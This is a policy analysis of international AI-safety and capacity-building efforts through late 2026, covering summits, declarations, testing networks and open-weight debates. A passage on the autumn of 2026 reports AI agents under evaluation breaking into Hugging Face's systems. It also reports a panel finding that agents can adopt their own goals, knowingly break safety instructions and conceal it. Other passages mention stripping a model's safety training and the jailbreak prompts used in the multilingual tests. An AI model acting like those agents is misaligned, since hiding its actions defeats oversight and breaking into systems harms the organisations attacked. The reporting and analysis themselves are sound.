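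Company commitments have delivered more than the other tools, at least on paper. At Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from the United States, China, Europe, the Middle East and elsewhere signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Their main promise, recorded in the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, was to publish frameworks for measuring the risks of their models before the next summit. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below the limits they had set. Most of the leading developers have since published a framework, so outsiders can now judge a company against its own promises. But each company chooses its own limits, judges whether a model has crossed them and can rewrite its framework when it becomes inconvenient, and the commitments give no government the power to fine it for doing so.

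Incident reporting is less developed, though almost everyone now wants it. Aviation authorities learn from near-misses because airlines report them in a common format. AI has no agreed definition of an incident, and Bengio asked the Security Council meeting for one, along with a shared reporting system. Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told Stokel-Walker that incident reporting is a good task for the UN because incidents cross borders, while countries can handle much of the rest themselves. Companies still largely decide what to tell foreign governments, and when.

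Capability thresholds have produced the least of any form of frontier-safety cooperation, though they would do the most. If tests show that a model can do a specified dangerous thing, a threshold requires its developer to add safeguards, call in outside evaluators or stop. The Seoul ministers' plan for thresholds listed things to consider, such as a model's capabilities, its safeguards and the ways people might misuse it. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines* noted that the text was not specific. The work then stalled at the Paris summit of 2025, which RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* describes as a pivot to "boosterism".

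Campaigners tried to revive the idea that September. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* asks governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that no AI system may cross. CeSIA, the French AI safety centre that coordinated the campaign, reports in *The AI industry is where banking was in 2006* that 12 Nobel laureates and 11 former heads of state signed the call. No such agreement existed in early December 2026.

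None of these tools lets an international body stop a company from doing anything. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, would leave enforcement to national governments. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026) asks every country to license AI developers, make their executives criminally liable for significant harm, and bar companies that fail basic safety requirements from its market. He also wants to halt the most dangerous research, above all AI that improves itself. Criminal liability would matter most in countries where the companies have executives and offices. Market access is the one form of pressure that almost any government could apply, but a developer could do without Moldova or Kenya more easily than it could do without 30 countries at once. This gives safety advocates a practical reason to want a forum with many members.

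### The autumn of 2026

In the summer of 2026 several companies' AI agents broke into real organisations' computer systems during tests. In the best-known case, agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Bengio said researchers had long warned that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it could together lead to loss of control. In his view, all three had now occurred together outside a laboratory.

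The Panel published its first thematic brief, on this incident, on 21 September. It found that people had neglected basic cybersecurity, a problem engineers know how to fix. Its more troubling conclusion was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. If the experts are right, better cybersecurity may delay similar incidents but won't remove the cause.

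On the same day Norway and Finland launched an appeal to governments and companies. Its text, in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), contains three demands:

- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents, and should make sure that countries in all regions can draw on scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation.
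- UN members should build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

Leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries signed at the launch, along with the President of the European Commission. Most of the countries were European, but Kenya, South Africa, Türkiye, the United Arab Emirates, Bahrain, Kazakhstan and Singapore also signed. By 25 September, 26 countries had signed, according to Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026). The United States and China did not sign. Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) notes that the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India did not sign at first either.

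The call goes further than any summit text since Seoul because its signatories want mandatory testing and are willing to discuss an institution with verification powers, though they ask the UN only to "explore" it. The countries that host most frontier developers did not sign, so the signatories can't impose testing where those developers are based. Tony Oweke, the former adviser to Kenya's UN mission, told Stokel-Walker that September's events would push companies to engage more with the UN but were unlikely to change anything material at the UN in the short run. He sees the review of the Panel and the Dialogue, in 2027 or 2028, as the chance to give them more power.

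France followed with its own declaration on 9 November, at a meeting President Emmanuel Macron hosted in Paris. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine states as signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Nine companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and Hugging Face. The declaration usually goes by the title of the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). Signing it was a change of direction for France, whose own summit had dropped the Seoul thresholds 21 months earlier.

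Signatories of the Paris Call agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository of testing methods. Developers promise mechanisms to shut down models under their control, even during training and internal use. Policymakers promise confidential channels for whistleblowers.

The qualifications are just as detailed. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing arrangements. The parties will explore whether a mechanism for cooperating on incidents "would help". The signatories did not agree on any shared limits to risk. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reported that CeSIA complained the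 text is too weak. The complaint is fair because a company could honour most of the Paris Call by carrying on with what it already does, though the promise of a shutdown mechanism gives regulators something concrete to check.

### Britain between safety and development

Britain did more than any other government to start this work. It hosted the first summit and provided the staff behind the International AI Safety Report. It also put an initial £100 million into the taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute.

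Britain has also funded capacity-building. At Bletchley, the government and partners including Canada and the Gates Foundation announced £80 million for AI in development, mainly in Africa, of which Britain was to provide £38 million. The British share was small, at less than 2% of the $3 billion that the UN later sought for its global fund. In February 2025 Keir Starmer's government announced that it would cut the overall aid budget from 0.5% to 0.3% of national income by 2027.

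British officials still put testing ahead of capacity-building. The UK government's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), dated 12 November, sets out a plan for the two countries' AI bodies to share methods for testing advanced models and what they know about the models' risks. It mentions capacity-building once, at the end of a sentence about international governance, and creates no legal obligations.

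Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to broker a global agreement. On 30 November 2026 his office outlined a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Unlike the Norway–Finland call, the G20 includes the United States, China and India. But it works by consensus, so any one of them can insist on weaker wording. A compact that all three sign will probably look more like the New Delhi Declaration than the Norwegian and Finnish text, unless Burnham settles for something narrow, such as rules for reporting incidents.

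### What the companies want

Three chief executives briefed the September meeting alongside Bengio. Altman said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can align them, monitor them and keep them safe, and called for common ways to measure capabilities and report incidents. Amodei first proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted common tests, ways for states to verify each other's commitments, and a system for notifying others of incidents that matter to global security.

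Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, had a different emphasis even though his company had been the victim in July. He worried most about the "asymmetry of powerful AI", meaning that attackers could have stronger systems than defenders and a few companies or countries could leave everybody else behind. He asked for mandatory sharing of full agent traces (the step-by-step records of what an AI agent did) and more open-source tools. He also warned against letting science-fiction imagery drive decisions.

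The companies speak more warmly but more vaguely about global access. Altman said that people should drive scientific and economic progress and share in its gains. Figures from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia sit on a commission on AI for Good that the International Telecommunication Union launched in July. At its first meeting, the commission called for action on access, trust and practical uses.

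All of these positions suit the companies that hold them. Wider access brings customers to model developers and to Nvidia, which sells the chips. Hugging Face's business is based on open-source AI. A large developer spends less on meeting one international testing standard than 30 national ones, and can spread that cost over far more sales than a start-up can. A company that is already ahead can also accept slower frontier development more easily. None of this makes the warnings false, and some of the companies have accepted duties that could cost them money, such as building the means to shut down a model in training. Oweke suggests judging companies by whether they take part, which is a harder test than their speeches. He says technology companies have urged governments to band together on safety but "have failed to show up in any meaningful ways" when the UN discusses AI.

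### Is frontier safety a Northern agenda?

Some researchers in AI ethics distrusted this agenda before Bletchley. In March 2023 thousands of people, including Bengio, signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell replied that the letter focused on hypothetical dangers and ignored harms companies were already causing by exploiting workers, taking data and concentrating power. Much of that harm falls on poorer countries. In January 2023 TIME reported that Kenyan workers earned less than $2 an hour for labelling violent and abusive text so that OpenAI could make ChatGPT safer.

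The critique is also economic. Carnegie Endowment (2024) warned that other governments could easily accept security-focused rules from the United States and Britain in exchange for access to the technology, even if those rules "end up concentrating development in a few countries". The danger is greatest for open-weight models, which give a university in Nairobi or Dhaka its best chance of working with advanced AI. A rule that kept such models off the internet would hurt that university far more than it would hurt OpenAI. The Paris signatories recognise the problem and want to address the removal of safeguards while "preserving the benefits of open-weight development", but they do not explain how.

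African researchers have disputed the claim that severe AI risks are only other countries' concern. Cecil Abungu, founder of the Nairobi research group ILINA Program, and his colleagues did so in a 2024 paper, *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*. A country with few intensive-care beds and no vaccine factory would suffer more from a pandemic engineered with an AI model's help than the country whose company built the model, and it would have had no say in the model's release.

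Concern about frontier AI also extends beyond the West. Xue Lan, the Tsinghua dean who defends China's capacity-building work, co-wrote *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024) with Bengio. The article, published in Science, calls for stronger national and international oversight. Costa Rica's technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, co-led the safety theme at the Geneva Dialogue. In *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (2026), she and Finlay call for developers to release new systems only after independent tests against agreed thresholds.

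The signatures of 2026 partly support this reply. William Ruto of Kenya and Cyril Ramaphosa of South Africa signed the Norway–Finland call in person, and Sierra Leone joined the Paris Call, though Germany did not. Still, only five of the 20 countries at the September launch belong to the Group of 77, two of those five are rich Gulf states, and none of the 20 is Latin American. Signing also places little burden on Kenya or South Africa, since neither has a frontier developer to restrain. Their leaders evidently think the danger is real, but they did not put it ahead of access. The text they signed also says that stronger oversight must not leave poorer countries further behind in sharing AI's benefits.

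The strongest objection is about who sets the agenda. The Pakistani digital-rights lawyer Nighat Dad told Stokel-Walker that "the brakes sit with a handful of AI companies" and with the few governments that host them. Bogantes Zamora and Finlay propose a modest remedy, a trust fund like the one that supports the UN's climate science panel, to pay for poorer governments, researchers and civil-society groups to attend. They also want a formal channel to carry the Scientific Panel's evidence into the Dialogue's negotiations before May 2027, because the scientists and diplomats now work separately.

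## Where the two aims compete and where each depends on the other

Capacity-building and frontier safety both need diplomats' time, public money, and access to advanced models and chips. All of these are limited, but the two aims compete only where more for one leaves less for the other, and how far that happens varies a good deal by resource.

### Time and money

Time is scarcest within a single meeting. If each of the 163 delegations in Geneva had spoken for three minutes, the speeches would have filled more than eight hours of a two-day session. The lack of time did little harm in July because, as GDN Online reported, nobody intended the first Dialogue to produce a treaty. In May 2027 governments will also have two days, but they must agree on priorities, and time spent on severe risk will leave less for data centres and training.

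The limit is looser over a whole year because governments keep adding meetings. Tanner and colleagues list four within about six weeks in the summer of 2026: a G7 summit with the heads of frontier AI companies, the Geneva Dialogue, the AI for Good summit and a UN forum on the information society. The autumn's safety meetings in New York and Paris did not reduce the time available at any of these. The two agendas can also share a venue. Britain's AI Security Institute said that government AI testers planned to meet at India's summit in February 2026.

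The large number of meetings is hardest on small states. France can send one team to a safety summit and another to a development forum, while a Caribbean foreign ministry may have one official for both. allAfrica (2026) reported Guterres as saying that 111 of the countries at the Geneva Dialogue had never before taken part in a discussion on AI. A newcomer needs fewer staff to follow one forum that covers both subjects than to follow two separate ones.

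The two aims show little sign of competing for public money. Safety institutes draw mostly on science and security budgets, while capacity-building abroad draws on aid. Britain cut aid in 2025 to fund defence, not AI testing. The sums also differ in scale, as Britain's initial funding for its AI taskforce would cover about 4% of the UN's proposed global fund.

Some spending serves both aims. For example, the salary of an engineer in Kampala who checks a health chatbot before the ministry buys it pays for safety work and also builds local capacity. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) studied twelve African projects that evaluated AI systems or the methods for testing them. One of them, a study of speech recognition by Sunbird AI in Uganda, needed only about 20 hours on an advanced chip, which would cost less than $100 at typical rental prices. A South African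 team had no outside funding and worked with university hardware, some rented computing and volunteer annotators. But all twelve projects relied on resources that ended with the project, and none documented all three things that lasting work needs: dedicated computing power, a permanent team and a mandate of several years.

The two aims overlap only partly. Testing whether a model could help someone make a pathogen takes specialists and secure facilities that do nothing for a rural clinic, and a crop-advice service doesn't reduce the risk of losing control of an AI system. In a poor country, the few engineers who could do either job may be harder to find than the funding.

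### Access to models and chips

Access is the hardest case, because the usual way to keep a dangerous tool from criminals is to let fewer people have it.

Under staged release, a developer gives a new model to its own staff, then to outside testers, then to selected customers, and to the public only if the earlier groups find no serious problem. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, holding back the largest version for nine months. The delay gives time to prepare only to the defenders the developer has chosen. A developer in San Francisco is more likely to know a large American bank than a central bank in West Africa. If the model is good at finding software flaws, the American bank can fix its systems months earlier, even though both banks may run the same software. Developers could reduce this unfairness by including poorer countries' cybersecurity teams in the early groups.

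In January 2025 the Biden administration announced an export control rule that let 18 allies buy advanced AI chips freely and capped sales to most other countries at roughly 50,000 of the best processors each through 2027. None of the 18 was in Africa, Latin America or South Asia. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May, before companies had to comply. The cap mattered to India and the Gulf states, which wanted very large data centres. It would hardly have affected a university in Malawi, because orders of up to about 1,700 chips did not count towards it, and the university could not have afforded nearly that many. For the poorest countries, the cap mattered mainly as a clear sign of which governments Washington trusted.

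### The dispute over open-weight models

Open-source advocates say that public scrutiny makes AI safer, an argument Mozilla set out in a joint statement in October 2023. They also argue that open models have practical benefits for development. A hospital that has downloaded a model can adapt it to a local language, keep patients' records on its own machines and go on using it if the developer raises prices or leaves the market. Access through a company's servers is less dependable. Adan and colleagues found that IrokoBench, an African-led project to test models in African languages, had to get its computing from five short-term sources and apply for each separately.

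Safety researchers object to the same permanence. Once thousands of people have copied a model, its developer can't recall it, see what they do with it or fix a fault in every copy. Gade and colleagues showed in 2023 that they could remove the safety training from one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200 while keeping its general abilities. Advocates of open models reply that the risk should be compared with what criminals can already do using closed models and public information. That was a good answer for Llama 2, which could not do much harm, but it gets weaker as open models improve. Countries with poor defences have as much to fear as anyone from criminals using free models.

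The evidence on how far developing countries rely on open-weight models is patchy. Some individual cases are clear, such as Sunbird AI's Sunflower models for Ugandan languages, which it built in 2025 on Qwen, an open-weight family from the Chinese company Alibaba. Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that people in Africa used DeepSeek, another Chinese developer's system, at two to four times the rate in other regions. But much of that use is probably of DeepSeek's free chatbot, which runs on the company's own servers, so the figure is better evidence of demand for cheap AI than of dependence on downloaded weights. Running a model locally also takes hardware, and Adan and colleagues cite a 2024 UN Development Programme finding that only 5% of Africa's AI specialists have the computing power they need.

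The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) supports the Scientific Panel's view that poor countries can benefit from AI without building the largest models. If so, limiting open release only for models shown in tests to have a specified dangerous ability would leave most current uses in poor countries unaffected. A limit based on a model's size or country of origin would do much more harm. Even the narrower limit would harm these countries if their hospitals and banks came to need the strongest AI agents to defend their networks.

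### Why a careful developer is not enough

In July 2026 Guterres told delegates in Geneva that when countries agree on how to test systems and assign responsibility, "safety travels with the technology", according to UNRIC's *From AI to 'killer robots'* (2026). Such agreements protect a country less if it cannot run the tests or respond when something goes wrong. Incident response teams, for example, detect, contain and investigate attacks on computer systems. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that the UN envoy Amandeep Singh Gill, citing the World Development Report, put the number of these teams at 500 in high-income countries and six in low-income countries.

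There are about 85 high-income economies and 25 low-income ones, so the averages are roughly six teams per rich country and one for every four poor countries. Many teams in rich countries serve a single company or university, so the ratio exaggerates the gap in national cover. Even so, most low-income countries must be without a team of their own. Better testing in California may make an AI agent less likely to break into a ministry's network in one of these countries, but it won't help anyone contain a break-in that does happen.

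Language causes a less visible problem. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint test by government institutes in ten languages, including English, Japanese, Kiswahili, Farsi and Telugu. Singapore's institute gave two open-weight models up to about 700 prompts in each language, covering privacy, intellectual property, violent and non-violent crime, and attempts to get round the models' rules. A third model judged whether each answer was acceptable. Human reviewers then checked its verdicts and overrode those they disagreed with.

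On average, 85% of one model's answers were acceptable, compared with 74% of the other's. Results in other languages were usually slightly worse than in English, by no more than about 10 to 15%, though on privacy the English results were worse. In Kiswahili, the two models differed by as much as 31 percentage points in some categories. A Kenyan ministry could therefore gain more safety by choosing the better model than by waiting for either developer to close the gap with English, but only if someone had tested both models.

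The automated judge was unreliable in some languages. It disagreed with the human reviewers on 18.9% of Japanese answers and 15% of Telugu ones, most often because it accepted answers that began with a warning but then gave harmful information. These findings are tentative because the institutes ran most tests only once, used few reviewers and tested models from 2024, but later work supports them. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites research in which models' safety judgements differed sharply across translations of the same content into twelve Indian languages. Developers can hire native speakers, but they have more reason to do so for Japanese than for a language whose speakers buy little.

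### Who runs the tests

The institutes behind this work belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until late 2025. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya is the only African member and the only one outside the high-income group. China and India are not members.

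Adan and colleagues traced what each member did in the network's three published joint tests. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the third, on AI agents, in July 2025. Kenya's staff had reviewed and analysed the Kiswahili answers in the earlier language test, and in this one they also wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation. But there is no record of Kenya running a model in any of the tests, and the leading institutes' tools scored its tasks. Those tools were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

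National income does not fully explain this division of labour, because there is no record of Canada running a model either. The documents don't show whether Kenya wanted to run one. Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate but, as far as public records show, no computing power of its own. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of a joint test. This would require very little of the larger institutes.

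The network finished its first guidance document in July 2026, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The most useful advice for a poor country may be in an accompanying French paper, which recommends that evaluators with few resources first identify the decision a test should inform, and start with light tests before paying for deeper ones. Southeast Asian governments are also setting up the ASEAN AI Safety Network, which a Malaysian minister discusses in Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026).

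None of the twelve African projects documented access to a commercial model before its release. African testers can warn a buyer or ask a developer to fix a model, but they cannot delay its launch.

### Trading access for restraint

Some researchers hope to resolve the dispute over access through benefit-sharing deals, in which countries with advanced AI would offer others computing power, use of models or a share of the profits in return for accepting safety rules. Robert Trager and his colleagues proposed a version in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). An international organisation would certify countries that enforced common safety standards. Members could then refuse to sell AI chips to uncertified countries or to import products made with AI from them.

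Whether anyone could check compliance with a deal depends on what the supplier provides. Inspectors can count the chips in a data centre and compare its electricity use with its declared work. A company that hosts a model on its own servers can log how customers use it. Copied model weights are much harder to trace. Recipients also need some assurance that the supplier will keep its side of the deal, since it can switch off a hosted model overnight.

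The closest precedent is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. States without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and to accept inspections, and in return the treaty recognised their right to peaceful nuclear technology. Nearly every state joined, and very few have built a bomb since. But India, which never joined, used a reactor Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes to make plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test. Suppliers then tightened their export rules, and developing countries have complained ever since that the promised technology comes with too many restrictions. AI would be harder to police than uranium because AI models can be copied.

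A bigger difference is who has something to give up. Many states that signed the nuclear treaty could have built a bomb eventually, so their promise not to was a real concession. Malawi would concede almost nothing by promising not to train a frontier model, because it could not train one anyway. The restraint that matters most would have to come from the United States and China, which are the ones providing access in this bargain. A country that can already download a capable Chinese model without signing anything also has less reason to accept conditions for an American one.

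Benefit-sharing makes more sense for countries that could host very large data centres, such as India and the Gulf states, or that might otherwise resell restricted chips. Smaller states could offer incident reports and a common position on which AI products to let into their markets. President Macron suggested something like this common position in a video message to the Bridgetown summit in November, arguing that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call before selling in a market.

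### Bridgetown, 23 November 2026

Barbados and the UN co-hosted the one-day Special Summit on AI Safety, which had more than 250 participants. One roundtable dealt with access, inclusion and linguistic diversity. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language report, Prime Minister Mia Mottley said that safety and inclusion were inseparable, because a state that cannot understand or regulate AI systems cannot protect its people.

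At the meeting, Guterres proposed a multilateral AI risk management framework with common approaches to testing, shared safeguards and standards, basic transparency rules, independent oversight of advanced models, and help for countries that cannot put these into practice alone. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wants member states to develop it within a year. Gill said beforehand that countries could use the framework to build their own safety institutions, and that it would not be a treaty or regulation. That makes it easier to accept but does little to restrain developers. It would probably most directly benefit governments that now have no testing method.

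Participants also proposed regional pools of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most AI, so that every country could have a basic level of computing power. This is the clearest case of one purchase serving both aims, because users of a Caribbean pool could adapt a hurricane-forecasting model and also test a health chatbot. But they could run only models whose weights they can obtain. Testing a closed model would still require the developer's permission, so strict limits on open release would make the pool less useful for both safety and development. The proposal leaves open who would pay for the chips, who would get to use them first and whether the exporting country could cut off supplies.

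When an interviewer asked whether an AI company should have to pay if one of its agents hacked a bank in Barbados, Mottley said it should. The island has not faced this yet. Joseph (2026), in *AI no immediate threat to financial system, CBB report finds*, reported earlier that month that Barbadian regulators had found no measurable AI threat to the financial system as a whole, though they wanted closer monitoring. To win compensation, the bank would have to notice the break-in, preserve the evidence, trace the agent to its developer, and enforce a judgment against a company that might have no assets in Barbados. A liability rule therefore depends on incident response in Barbados and legal cooperation from other countries.

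Mottley also said that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off a company's models in an emergency. "It has to be a condition of the sale," she said. A contract could give Barbados that power over services it buys, but it would not stop an agent attacking from abroad or disable a model that someone had already downloaded. Hospitals that relied on the service would also lose access in a shutdown, so they would need a substitute ready. With fewer than 300,000 people, Barbados would struggle to get such a clause from a large developer on its own. The Caribbean Community, its regional bloc, could ask for the clause on behalf of all its members.

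The organisers planned no negotiated outcome, which saved weeks of drafting but left every government free to ignore the result. The summit issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, which urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. According to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety stresses need for human-centric and well-governed...*, Finland's transport ministry stressed good governance and a fairer sharing of benefits, and its minister said the summit had heeded the Norway–Finland call. The wording could satisfy supporters of either agenda, but nobody had committed to paying for the GPU pools or negotiating the framework. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to decide whether to pursue the framework.
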